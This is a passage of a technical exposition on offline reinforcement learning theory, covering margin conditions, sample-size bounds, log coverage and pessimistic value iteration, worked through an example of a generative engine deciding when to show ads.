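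The published theorem assumes the error bound for each state and action separately, but its proof treats the learned policy as if it were independent of the data. The same data determine both the policy and the errors, so the policy could steer users towards states whose estimated values are too high. The proof is sound if the bound covers the largest error over all states and actions at once, as assumed above. Hu, Kallus and Uehara prove this stronger kind of bound for fitted Q-iteration with linear functions, so their rates for that method remain valid. For the plug-in method, Proposition B.6 also bounds all action-value errors at once, by B / (1 − β), so the fast rates follow whenever the largest errors in m̂, r̂ and ρ̂ have suitable tails.

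The prediction was tested in a simulation with two actions, a state of two numbers between 0 and 1, and β = 0.9. A coin flip chose each logged action. Fitted Q-iteration was run on logs of 64 to 512 transitions, 70 times for each size. On a log-log plot of the resulting policies' regret against the number of transitions, the fitted slope was −0.96 ± 0.08 (75% confidence interval). Regret of order 1/n would give a slope of −1, and the older theory gives −0.5. A 95% interval would be about ±0.14, which still excludes −0.5 by a wide margin. But the simulation covers only one problem, with the correct functional form and a perfectly balanced log.

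The constants in the theory are too large to explain why regret was falling so fast on such small logs. For five features and β = 0.9, the bound on the typical error is at least 36,000 / √n, even if the log covers the features as well as possible and the payoffs and coefficients are no larger than about one half. The bound drops below 1 only after 1.3 billion transitions. The theorem predicts the slope correctly but gives no useful estimate of the regret at any realistic sample size.

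### Problems with finitely many states

With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest positive gap, so α = ∞. If the error in every action value is less than half that gap, the learned policy is optimal. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially in n, so expected regret does too.

The constant δ₀ in Lemma 5, a lower bound on the nonzero gaps, appears to be misprinted. It is given as one over the smallest positive gap, but for the argument to work, it should be the smallest positive gap itself. In the small example that gap is 0.047, and the printed formula would give 21. The printed formula would also imply that problems with smaller gaps are easier to learn.

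The small example has only one state, so it shows the exponential decay clearly. Expected regret falls from 0.045 with 1,000 logged ad-free answers to 0.004 with 4,000 and to less than 0.00001 with 16,000, while the standard error of m̂ halves at each step.

Exponential decay is eventually faster than 1/n, but it can take a lot of data to set in. If the gap were 0.0047 instead of 0.047, the firm would need roughly a hundred times as much data to reach the same probability of choosing correctly. Until then, its regret could look much like its regret in a problem with no margin.

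### What a gap is worth when the log is incomplete

The fast rates of Hu, Kallus and Uehara require a log that covers every feature of the problem well. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) studies how much a gap helps if the log covers only what an optimal policy would do. The problems have S states, H periods and payoffs between 0 and 1. The algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its estimated values.

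Let C* be the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy reaches a state and action and how often the logging policy did. Earlier work had shown that a regret of at most ε takes about H³SC* / ε² logged trajectories in the worst case. If the smallest positive gap is Δ_min, Wang and colleagues give a bound of about H⁴SC* / (ε · Δ_min). Making ε ten times smaller then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. Because of the extra factor of H, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below Δ_min / H, which is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.05 and twenty periods.

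Exponential decay is impossible under this assumption, because some important states may be rare. Suppose one user in ten thousand reaches a state where the choice of action matters a great deal. A log of a thousand users will probably contain no one in that state, so a large gap there doesn't help the analyst. Wang and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound showing that the dependence on 1/ε can't be improved. If the logging policy instead reaches each state and action that an optimal policy needs with probability at least P, about H³ / (P · Δ_min²) trajectories are enough to find an exactly optimal policy with high probability, and this number doesn't depend on the target ε.

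A gap can also make up for a weak model of the value function. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, assume only that the log covers an optimal policy and that the analyst's sets of candidate functions contain the optimal value function and the ratio of optimal to logged visits. Under these assumptions, their algorithm can estimate the value of an optimal policy but may fail to find a good policy. It succeeds if the best action in every state is better than all others by a known gap, because it can then discard every candidate value function with a smaller gap. If the gap is unknown, their method needs a small amount of live interaction.

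Mao and Zhang (2024), in *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making*, object that such bounds favour problems with large gaps, even though choosing the wrong action does little harm when the gap is small. This is a fair objection to bounds that depend on the smallest gap, but the margin condition already accounts for the limited harm of small mistakes. Mao and Zhang also state a regret of order 1/n for logs with partial coverage and no gap assumption. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier worst-case result of 1/ε², because when two actions differ in value by about 1/√n, no method can reliably tell from n observations which is better, and a wrong guess loses about 1/√n in value.

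More recent work has taken the margin condition in several directions:

- *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) obtains rates faster than n^(−1/2) for greedy policies in control problems, with a matching lower bound. Regret there depends on how quickly the action value falls as the decision maker moves away from the best action.
- *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies one-step decisions made live. It extends fast rates to methods that search a fixed set of policies, even if the set leaves out the best possible policy.
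- *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) looks for policies that still work if the population changes. The original algorithm had a bias of order n^(−1/2), which cancelled any benefit from the margin, so fast rates required a new algorithm.
- *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) takes a different route, a penalty on policies that depart from a reference policy.

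### Random queries in the generative engine

The generative engine makes the margin condition easier to satisfy because each query is a fresh random draw, whatever state the user is in. The bound below is new, but it combines this property with arguments already given.

The gap is today's expected ad revenue minus the discounted future advantage of an ad-free answer. Suppose that, among queries with the same future advantage, expected ad revenue has a probability density of at most f. The gap is within δ of zero only if that revenue falls in an interval of length 2δ, which happens with probability at most 2fδ. The margin condition therefore holds with α = 1 and C = 2f in every state, so it doesn't matter which states the learned policy visits.

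Now let ε_Δ be the largest error in the estimated gap. In any period, the learned policy makes a mistake with probability at most C · ε_Δ, and the mistake costs at most ε_Δ. By the performance-difference identity,

regret ≤ C · ε_Δ² / (1 − β).

The bound from the previous section was ε_Δ / (1 − β), which allows for a mistake in every period.

In the baseline simulations of Zhang and colleagues, query profitability is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. In other runs they skew it towards high or low values, and the density peaks at about 2.5. Profitability affects both ad revenue and the chance that the user engages, so the density of the gap also depends on how steeply the gap rises with profitability. If the gap rises by at least k per unit of profitability in the baseline case, C is 2/k.

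Suppose that in the small example an ad earns an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6 in each period, instead of always earning 0.3, and the firm sees the amount before it chooses. The average is still 0.3, and nothing else changes. The optimal policy now shows an ad whenever it would earn more than 0.331, and each user is worth 2.700.

If the firm estimates m at 0.05 instead of 0.06, it sets the cutoff at 0.269. It then wrongly shows ads on the 10% of queries that fall between the two cutoffs, losing an average of 0.031 on each. The regret is 0.0195, or 0.7% of what the user is worth. In the original example, the regret from the same error was 14%, because every decision had the same gap and the error reversed all of them. Halving the error, with an estimate of 0.055, reduces the regret to 0.0046, slightly less than a quarter as much.

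Here ε_Δ is 0.063 and C is 2/0.6 = 3.3, so the new bound is 0.26, compared with 1.25 for the old one. Correcting for churn as before reduces the new bound to 0.09. It is still loose because gaps between zero and ε_Δ average only half of ε_Δ and because the firm errs on only one side of the cutoff. Accounting for both gives 0.023, close to the true regret.

The table compares expected regret per user in the two versions of the example.

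| Logged ad-free answers | Every ad earns 0.3 | Ads earn between 0 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| 16,000 | Below 0.00001 | 0.0006 |

Variation in ad revenue helps the firm when it has little data, because a moderate error makes only some of its decisions wrong. With a lot of data, the firm does better if every ad earns the same, because it then almost never makes a mistake. When revenue varies, some queries are always close to the cutoff, so expected regret falls only as 1/n.

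Real ad prices may not be spread smoothly. If an advertiser pays the same price on thousands of queries, a large share of decisions can have almost the same gap. If that gap is near zero, C is very large and the engine behaves more like the original example.

### Consistency without a rate

Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about close calls in Corollary B.7. They show that if the largest errors in m̂, r̂ and ρ̂ all go to zero, the estimated value function and action gaps converge to the true ones, and the regret goes to zero in every state. The learned policy also eventually makes the right choice at any given state and query where the gap isn't zero.

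The corollary doesn't specify how long this takes, which depends on the query. A query with a gap of 0.001 needs much more accurate estimates than one with a gap of 0.1. When ad revenue varies smoothly, the learned policy may never be right about all queries at once. The margin condition addresses this, because it implies that the share of queries on which the policies disagree is at most C · ε_Δ^α.

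Neither result helps if the errors don't go to zero. With the confounded log described earlier, the firm would lose 0.131 per user in the version where ads earn between 0 and 0.6, no matter how much data it collected.

### Working without α

A firm doesn't know α, and it is hard to estimate. Whether α is 1 or 1/3 depends on how many true gaps are smaller than the estimation error. The firm can't learn much about that number from a histogram of estimated gaps, because the estimates near zero are mostly noise.

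The firm can avoid the problem by counting close calls in the estimated model. Suppose it has a confidence bound U on the error in every estimated gap. If the learned policy makes a mistake on a query, the true and estimated gaps have opposite signs, or the true gap is zero. Since the two differ by at most U, the mistake costs at most U − |Δ̂|. The regret is therefore at most

1 / (1 − β) times the largest value, over all states, of the average over queries of max(U − |Δ̂|, 0).

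The firm can compute this bound once it has U and the distribution of queries. In the example with varying revenue and m̂ = 0.05, setting U to the actual error of 0.063 gives a bound of 0.13, or 0.045 after correcting for churn.

A small enough U is hard to find. With the general result ε_Δ ≤ 2B / (1 − β), the new bound for smooth ad revenue becomes 4CB² / (1 − β)³. At β = 0.95 and C = 2, this is smaller than the bound of 2B / (1 − β) from comparing whole policies only if B is below about 0.0006, which requires a far more accurate model than most logs can provide. To benefit from rare close calls, a firm therefore has to estimate the error in the gap directly, for instance by solving the model again at both ends of its confidence intervals.

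The maximum over states can also be a problem because it includes states that the log barely covers, where U may be very large. A firm could restrict the maximum to the states its new policy will reach. If the state itself determines how close the decision is, the margin condition must also hold in those states, and a log produced by a different policy may contain few of them.

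## How many logged observations are needed

A firm can make little use of a guarantee stated in terms of estimation errors until it knows how many logged observations will make those errors small enough. The number depends heavily on how it is calculated. To separate this question from gaps in the data, we assume that every cell, or combination of state, query type and format, has n independent observations.

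### Worst-case counts

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.95, so no user is worth more than V_max = 20. As before, Hoeffding's inequality limits each estimation error to √(log(2/δ) / (2n)), with failure probability δ. If the errors in engagement, payoff and retention are all at most e, the one-step error is at most

B = e + 0.95 × (2e + e) × 20 = 58e.

Comparing whole policies then bounds the regret by 2B / (1 − β) = 2,320e. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the firm needs e to be at most about 0.00043. At 95% confidence in a single estimate, that requires about 10 million observations in the cell. Under the bound published by Zhang and colleagues, 2B / (1 − β)² = 46,400e, the same guarantee requires about 4 billion observations.

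The ratio is the factor of 400 found earlier, the square of the published bound's extra 1 / (1 − β). If ε is the largest regret the firm will accept, the sharper bound needs roughly

n = 18 · log(2/δ) / ((1 − β)⁴ · ε²),

and the published one has (1 − β)⁶ in place of (1 − β)⁴. For the same target at β = 0.99, the two counts are 6.6 billion and 66 trillion.

These figures cover one estimate, but the bounds depend on the largest error in any cell. With K estimates, the firm has to replace δ with δ/K, as it did when certifying many decisions at once. A model with 1,000 cells and three estimates in each needs 31 million observations per cell instead of 10 million. This increase is modest because K appears only inside the logarithm. The number of cells raises the total more, since the firm needs 31 million observations in each of the 1,000 cells, or 31 billion in all.

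The structure of the generative-engine model reduces the number of cells to estimate. Suppose there are 50 query topics, two formats and 100 user states, each a combination of experience and ad exposure. If engagement, payoffs and retention all depended on topic, format and user state, the model would have 10,000 cells. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, engagement and payoffs depend only on topic and format, which makes 100 cells, and retention depends only on the user's state, which makes another 100. Each row of the log counts towards one cell of each kind, so the firm needs about a hundredth of the data. Some of this reduction is lost if users tire of ads or if each query depends on the last one. Zhang and colleagues note that if queries are dependent, the state has to include the current query.

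Worst-case bounds give far higher counts than most problems need. In the example solved by hand, the sharper bound on regret is 760 times the error in the conversion probability m, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take 107 million logged ad-free answers. But the firm has no regret as long as its estimate of m is above the break-even point of 0.0517, and about 2,200 answers make that 95% likely.

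### Noise in the value of the next state

The worst-case count is calculated as if every probability error moved users between the best and worst possible futures. The Bellman equation uses the transition probabilities only to compute the expected value of the user's next state. If the firm knew the true value function, it could estimate this expected value directly by averaging the next state's value over the n rows. The standard error would be σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of the next state's value.

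The number of possible next states doesn't appear in this formula. If a user could move to any of 10,000 states, 1,000 rows would be too few to estimate every probability well. The estimated average value over those states would still be accurate to within a few multiples of σ/√1,000, because errors in the individual probabilities mostly cancel.

In the small example, an unsubscribed user who gets an ad-free answer becomes a subscriber worth 10 with probability 0.06, stays unsubscribed and worth 2.394 with probability 0.846, and leaves, which is worth 0, with probability 0.094. The standard deviation of these values is 1.99. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the user is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 and the standard deviation is 5.

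Under the policy of always giving ad-free answers, a user spends 5.09 discounted periods unsubscribed, so the standard error of the policy's estimated value is about 0.95 × 5.09 × 1.99 / √n = 9.6/√n. The firm needs about 36,000 rows to estimate this value to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. It would need 6.7 million rows if it used Hoeffding's inequality with the full 20 discounted periods.

Bernstein's inequality turns this into a guarantee. It bounds the error in the average by

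√(2σ² · log(2/δ) / n) + 2V_max · log(2/δ) / (3n).

The largest possible value still appears, but only in a term that shrinks as 1/n and is soon negligible.

### Total variance along a trajectory

Using σ instead of its maximum helps when σ is small. It also improves the worst case, because σ can't be large in every period.

Let G be the total discounted payoff from one user under a fixed policy, and suppose for simplicity that payoffs are known once the state and action are. At the start, G is uncertain. Each transition resolves part of the uncertainty, and by the law of total variance the parts add up:

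Var(G) = the sum over t of β^(2(t+1)) · E[σ²(s_t)].

Since G lies between 0 and 20, its variance is at most 100. This limit applies to the total variance contributed by all the periods, but a worst-case calculation uses 100 for each period separately.

The value error depends on the sum of the standard deviations across periods. If 20 periods each had a standard deviation of 10, the sum would be 200. If a total variance of 100 is split equally among them, each has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so the sum is only about 45. This is the worst case, because an equal split gives the largest sum of standard deviations for a fixed total variance.

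The full proof must also account for discounting, because the variances are weighted by β^(2t) and the value error by β^t. Agarwal and colleagues show that this mismatch increases the bound by at most a factor of √2, and they bound the discounted sum of standard deviations by √(2 / (1 − β)³), which is 126 at β = 0.95. Without the total-variance argument, the same calculation gives 1 / (1 − β)² = 400. The argument therefore reduces the required number of observations per cell by a factor of ten at this β, and reduces its growth with the horizon from 1 / (1 − β)⁴ to 1 / (1 − β)³.

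Noise in payoffs matters less. Agarwal and colleagues point out that estimating average payoffs takes only about 1 / ((1 − β)² ε²) observations per cell, so most of this theory treats payoffs as known.

### Bounds for a particular problem

The rate of 1 / (1 − β)³ still describes the hardest problems. For a fixed policy, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, bound the error of the plug-in value by quantities that belong to the problem at hand. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is

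(β · Σσ + σ_r / (1 − β)) / √n + β · span / ((1 − β) · n).

Here Σσ is the discounted sum of standard deviations from the worst starting state, σ_r measures the noise in payoffs, and span is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. The bound applies once n is at least of order 1 / (1 − β)².

Pananjady and Wainwright prove a second version that replaces the unknown quantities with estimates, so an analyst can compute it from the data. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give a confidence interval, but the analyst can use it to see how the error will shrink as the log grows and which starting states have the least certain values.

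In one three-state process, the error is proportional to 1 / (1 − β). The best general bound grows as 1 / (1 − β)^(3/2), and the bound from contraction alone grows as 1 / (1 − β)². At β = 0.99, the process therefore needs 100 times fewer observations than the best general bound implies, and 10,000 times fewer than the contraction bound implies.

Pananjady and Wainwright checked the theory on a process with two states. The first gives a reward of 1 per period until the process moves, with a small probability, to the second, which it never leaves. They varied the second state's reward from 0 to almost 1, drew 10,000 observations per state, and averaged the error over 1,000 trials at each of several discount factors. The error grew roughly as (1 − β)^(−3/2) when the second state's reward was 0, and roughly as (1 − β)^(−1/2) when the two rewards differed by only 1 − β. Both rates match the theory.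 With the smaller difference in rewards, the states have values of 19.75 and 19 at β = 0.95, so an error in the transition probability has little effect on the estimated values. This case needs about 1/400 as many observations as the case with a reward of 0 for the same accuracy.

The last term of the bound matters when a very rare outcome is worth a great deal. For these problems, Pananjady and Wainwright propose splitting the observations into groups, averaging the next state's value within each group, and using the median of those averages. This removes the span from the bound. But the method has a drawback for a firm whose profits come from rare events. Suppose one row in a thousand leads to a customer worth 1,000, so the true average is 1. With 1,000 rows in 20 groups, most groups contain no such customer, so the median is zero. The ordinary average varies widely from sample to sample,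 but its expected value is 1.

### From a fixed policy to the learned policy

Comparing whole policies requires bounding two value errors, one for the optimal policy g* and one for the plug-in policy ĝ. The variance argument covers g* directly, because g* doesn't depend on the log. It doesn't cover ĝ, because Bernstein's inequality requires a value function that is independent of the rows being averaged, and the firm used the same rows to choose ĝ and to compute its estimated value V̂.

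Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that the plug-in method estimates the optimal action values to within ε with about 1 / ((1 − β)³ ε²) observations per cell. But under Singh and Yee's bound, acting greedily on these estimates can multiply the error by another factor of 1 / (1 − β). In 2013 Azar, Munos and Kappen proved that the plug-in policy avoids this loss if the log is very large. Their proof required the estimates to be accurate for many policies at once.

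Agarwal and colleagues found a way to separate the value function from the data. For a given state s, they change the estimated model so that a user who reaches s stays there forever and is worth a fixed amount u. The changed model does not use the rows that start in s, so its value function is independent of them. If u equals V̂(s), the changed model has the same optimal value function as the original. V̂ therefore depends on the rows from s only through the single number u. The proof applies Bernstein's inequality at each point of a fine grid of values for u, one of which must be close to V̂(s). Changing u changes every other value by at most the same amount, so the gaps in the grid add little error, and the number of grid points appears in the bound only inside a logarithm.

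This result extended the guarantee to much smaller logs. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2020) then extended it to every meaningful level of accuracy, for a version of the method that adds small random amounts to the payoffs before planning. Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen showed in 2025 that the random amounts are unnecessary.

All these results have the same rate of 1 / ((1 − β)³ ε²) observations per cell, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They differ in how much data the firm must have before the rate applies. The table gives these thresholds for 10,000 states and β = 0.95.

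| Result | Largest regret covered | Observations per cell needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues in 2013 | 0.045 | 4,000,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 4.5 | 400 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 (the maximum) | 20 |

With 10,000 states and two actions, a general transition model contains 200 million probabilities. At 400 observations per cell, the log has only 8 million rows. That is too few to estimate the transition model accurately, but the firm can start to find good policies because it only needs accurate averages of the value function. The earliest bound that Agarwal and colleagues list, a 1999 result for a version of Q-learning, grows as 1 / (1 − β)⁷. At β = 0.95 that factor is 1.28 billion, compared with 8,000 for 1 / (1 − β)³.

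### Why no method can do much better

Chen and colleagues show that the cube is unavoidable, using a two-state process like the one above. The good state gives a reward of 1 per period, and the bad state gives 0 forever. They set the probability of moving to the bad state at (1 − β) / (3β). At β = 0.95, this probability is 0.0175 and the good state has a value of 15.

After n observations, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.131/√n. An error in this probability causes an error about 214 times as large in the value, so the value has a standard error of 28/√n. Estimating the value to within 1 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 observations. At β = 0.99, the same calculation gives 400,000, which is 132 times as many. This is close to the 5³ = 125 expected if the number of observations grows with the cube of 1/(1 − β), which is 5 times as large at this β.

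The exponent comes from two effects. The standard error of an estimated probability near 1 − β is proportional to √(1 − β), and the value's sensitivity to that probability is proportional to 1 / (1 − β)². Their product is (1 − β)^(−3/2), and the required n grows as its square, (1 − β)^(−3). To show that no estimator can improve on this rate, Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the process whose values differ by more than 2ε. With too few observations, the two versions produce almost the same data, so any estimator must often be wrong by more than ε in at least one of them.

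The construction for policies is a family of problems in which one action in each state is slightly better at keeping the process in the good part of the system. A learner has to find that action separately in every state, so the total number of observations needed is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Because the difference between the actions shrinks with the target ε, these problems don't contradict the faster rates available when such small differences are rare.

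Chen and colleagues use the same family to prove a lower bound for estimating action values, but that part of the proof has an error. When ε = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the best action is worth 16.13. They give the value of a wrong action as 15, which is the value of choosing it in every period. Choosing it once and acting optimally afterwards is worth 16.06, so the two action values are much closer than the proof requires. The result for policies still holds because a policy that prefers the wrong action keeps choosing it. For action values, the two-state process still gives the cubic rate, but without the logarithm of the number of cells.

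Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, also report gaps in the original 2013 proof of the lower bound for action values. They prove a new one for policies, along with an upper bound that matches it up to a constant. With S states and A actions, the plug-in method needs a total of order

S · A · log(S · A / δ) / ((1 − β)³ · ε²),

and no method that fixes the number of observations per cell in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their upper bound replaces the grid of values for u with two endpoints. The error in the Bellman equation at s always increases with u, so controlling it at a value below V̂(s) and a value above it is enough. This removes β and ε from the logarithm. In a further refinement, the span of the optimal value function replaces one factor of 1 / (1 − β), which helps when all states are worth similar amounts.

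### From rates to an actual number

A minimax rate describes how the need for data grows, but it is a poor guide to how many rows a particular firm should collect. Zurek and Chen's upper bound has an explicit constant of 37² = 1,369. For two states, two actions, β = 0.95 and a regret of at most 1, it requires 78 million observations per cell at 95% confidence. The worst-case count for the same four cells is 17 million. Zurek and Chen's theorem has the better rate and covers more general transitions than the engine's, but it gives the smaller number only when β is above about 0.989. The constant in their lower bound is about 96 million times smaller than the one in their upper bound, so the true requirement for a given problem could be almost anywhere between the two bounds.

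A firm with a small pilot log can get a more useful estimate of how many rows it needs by simulation. It treats the fitted model as true, draws artificial logs of several sizes from it, applies the plug-in method to each, and records the regret. Because the result depends on the pilot estimates, the firm should repeat the simulation with values from across their confidence intervals. In the small example, a firm with a pilot estimate of m = 0.09 would conclude that a few hundred rows are plenty, but at the true value of 0.06 it needs thousands.

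Real logs also contain less information than the same number of independent rows would, because several rows often come from the same user, whose unrecorded habits make the outcomes similar. If each user contributes 20 rows to a cell and the correlation between a user's outcomes is 0.1, the variance of the cell's average is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be with independent rows. A cell of 100,000 rows then gives an average about as precise as one from 34,000 independent rows.

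The firm also needs more data if users respond differently in each of H periods, because it has to estimate a separate model for each one. Chen and colleagues give the requirement as about H³/ε² observations for each combination of state, action and period, or S · A · H⁴ / ε² in total. With 20 periods, the firm needs 20 times as much data as it would if it could use each observation for all periods.

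## When the logs do not cover what the new policy would do

The counts so far apply when every cell holds the same number of rows. In a real log, the number of rows in each cell depends on the logging policy. As in the earlier example of ad exposure, a new policy may take users to states with hardly any rows, even when the logging policy satisfies overlap.

Suppose the old policy chose between an ad and an ad-free answer by coin flip, which gives as much overlap as two formats allow. The chance that a user's first twenty answers were all ad-free is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. If 10% of users also leave after each answer, only about one in eight million users receives twenty ad-free answers in a row. Under a policy that always gives ad-free answers, every user who stays for twenty answers has such a run, so the firm would have to predict these users' behaviour from a log that contains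 almost no such runs.

The problem is milder in the model of Zhang and colleagues, where a user's state changes only when the user engages. Suppose users engage with 60% of ad-free answers and 30% of ads. Under the coin flip, two-thirds of engagements are with ad-free answers, so a user's first twelve engagements are all ad-free with probability (2/3)^12, or about one in 130. A large log could still include some of these users.

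### Measuring coverage

Researchers measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient. For a policy g, d^g(s, a) is the share of its discounted visits that go to state s and action a, and d^log(s, a) is the share of log rows with that state and action. The coefficient of g is the largest value of d^g(s, a) / d^log(s, a) over all states and actions. A coefficient of 50 means that some state-action pair's share of the new policy's discounted visits is 50 times its share of the log rows.

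*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full coverage from partial coverage. Full coverage requires the coefficient to stay below a single finite limit for all policies. Partial coverage requires a finite limit only for the optimal policy, whose coefficient is the C* from the earlier bounds for incomplete logs.

The two conditions can differ enormously. Suppose the state records the whole sequence of formats, and the old policy gave ad-free answers 90% of the time. After twenty periods, the coefficient is (1/0.9)^20, or about 8, for a policy that always gives ad-free answers, and 10^20 for one that always shows ads. If ad-free answers are optimal, the log is good enough for finding the best policy, even though it is useless for evaluating the policy that always shows ads.

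Overlap limits the ratio for a single decision, but the ratios multiply over successive decisions. If the old policy showed each format with probability at least η, the coefficient can reach (1/η)^t after t decisions. At η = 0.02, it can reach about 300 million after five decisions. This is finite, so full coverage technically holds, but no firm has that many users available for data collection.

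### What a passive log can teach

A firm might hope to avoid this by choosing a better logging policy in advance. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no choice works for every problem. With S states, A actions and H periods, any method needs at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

logged episodes to be confident of finding a policy within ε of the optimum, where an episode is one user's history. With discounting, the number is of order A^min(S−1, H+1), and H is the number of periods before β^H falls to 2ε. At β = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, H is 31. With two formats, the bound is then about a million users for 21 states and four billion for 100 states, up to a constant.

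The proof uses a problem known as a combination lock. The states form a chain with a reward at the end. In each state, one action moves the user forward and every other action makes the reward unreachable. The analyst chooses the logging policy without knowing which actions are correct. For any policy, there is a lock whose correct action in each state is taken with probability at most 1/A, so almost no users in the log reach the reward.

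Choosing every action equally often is therefore the safest logging policy. If the firm shows ads on 10% of queries, the hardest twenty-step lock is the one where showing an ad is correct at every step, and the number of users needed rises from a million to 10^20. Xiao and colleagues also show that even when the old policy is within 2ε of the optimum, halving its shortfall can take the same exponential number of episodes.

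The plug-in method is still nearly the best available in one sense. When the log comes from uniformly random actions, Xiao and colleagues prove that it needs at most about

S³ · A^(min(H, S)+2) / ((1 − β)⁴ · ε²)

episodes to get within a small multiple of ε. The exponent almost matches the lower bound, so no cleverer method can remove the exponential growth. But the remaining factors are large. For 21 states, two formats and β = 0.95, the two bounds differ by a factor of more than ten billion, which leaves plenty of room for one method to beat another.

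The exponent depends on the number of states because a longer horizon matters only if it lets the user reach new states. In a deterministic system with S states, a user can get to any reachable state within S − 1 steps, and choosing each action by coin flip produces the right sequence with probability at least 1/2^(S−1). Learning from a passive log is feasible when there are few states or few periods.

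A generative engine also differs from a combination lock, where the early states give no information about the final ones. Retention in the model rises with ad-free experience and falls with ad exposure. If retention at s = 6 and c = 0 is well estimated from the log, it is therefore a lower limit for every state with more ad-free experience and no ads. A firm considering a switch to ad-free answers can plan with this limit. For a firm considering more ads, the same assumption gives only an upper limit, and retention at high exposure could be anywhere below it.

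### Why the plug-in policy seeks out bad estimates

Maximization tends to lead the plug-in policy to states and actions that the log covers badly, so poor coverage does more harm than it would if the policy avoided them.

Suppose the firm has an established format worth 0.3 per answer, with 10,000 logged rows, and ten experimental formats worth 0.1 per answer, with 10 rows each. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.01 for the established format and 0.32 for each experimental one. About 95% of the time, at least one of the ten experimental formats gets a higher estimate than the established format by luck, and the plug-in rule chooses an experimental format. Averaged over all cases, the rule loses 0.19 per answer.

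Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the estimates and the choice. More logged data on the established format would not help.

A wrong choice loses more over many periods because the firm repeats it. In the small example solved by hand, suppose the firm has also tried a sponsored paragraph on 20 users. The paragraph earns 0.5 per answer, but a user who sees it has only a 70% chance of coming back. Always using it is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) = 1.49, less than the 2.394 from ad-free answers. But there is an 11% chance that 17 or more of the 20 test users come back. Always using it would then appear to be worth at least 2.60, so the plug-in policy would show it to everyone, and the firm would lose 0.90 per user.

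### Where the regret comes from

The earlier comparison of whole policies bounded regret by the value errors of the optimal policy g* and the plug-in policy ĝ. It used the largest one-step error everywhere, which is no use when some cells are almost empty. A better version gives each cell its own limit. Let b(s, a) be at least as large as the one-step error for action a in state s, where s includes the current query. Weighting these limits by visits gives

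regret ≤ Σ_t β^t · E_{g*}[b(s_t, a_t)] + Σ_t β^t · E_ĝ[b(s_t, a_t)].

The sum over g* measures how uncertain the estimates are along the optimal policy's path, so it is small if the log covers that path well. The sum over ĝ measures the same uncertainty along the plug-in policy's path. It can be large even when the log covers the optimal policy perfectly, as the sponsored paragraph illustrates.

Jamieson proves a version for problems with H periods, known payoffs and at least one row in every cell in the lecture slides *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The limit for a cell with n rows is b = H · √(log(8SAH/δ) / (2n)), and both sums have an extra factor of 2. The limit for a cell with 10 rows is about 32 times as large as for one with 10,000.

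### Pessimistic value iteration

Subtracting b from the estimated values removes the sum over the learned policy. This is the principle of pessimism, which Jin and colleagues turned into an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. For a discounted problem, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Estimate the primitives from the log, and count the rows behind each estimate.
2. Compute an allowance b(s, a) for every cell, large enough to exceed all the one-step errors at once with, say, 95% confidence.
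3. Run value iteration on the estimated model, but subtract b(s, a) from each action's value before taking the maximum. Call the resulting value function V⁻.
4. In each state, take the action with the largest reduced value. Call this policy g⁻.

With a fixed number of periods, the algorithm starts at the last period and works backwards. Jin and colleagues also raise any negative value to zero when payoffs can't be negative.

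The proof is short. The reduced value of an action is

Q⁻(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + β · Ê[V⁻(s⁺)] − b(s, a),

where Ê is the average over next states in the estimated model, and a user who leaves counts as zero. The estimates are off by at most b, so Q⁻(s, a) is no more than r(s, a) + β · E[V⁻(s⁺)], the same quantity with the true primitives. In every state, then, V⁻ is at most today's true payoff under g⁻ plus the discounted true average of V⁻. Applying this inequality period after period shows that V⁻ is no larger than the true value of g⁻. The firm therefore never earns less than V⁻ on average, as long as the allowances are valid.

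Q⁻ is also at most 2b below the version with true primitives. Since g⁻ picks the largest reduced value, V⁻ is at least the reduced value of the optimal policy's action. The shortfall V − V⁻ is therefore at most 2b for that action plus the discounted average shortfall in the next state. Following the optimal policy from period to period gives

V − V^{g⁻} ≤ V − V⁻ ≤ 2 Σ_t β^t · E_{g*}[b(s_t, a_t)].

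The guarantee now depends only on the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, although that uncertainty counts twice. The number of rows for formats that the optimal policy never uses doesn't affect the guarantee, and the firm doesn't need to know in advance which formats those are.

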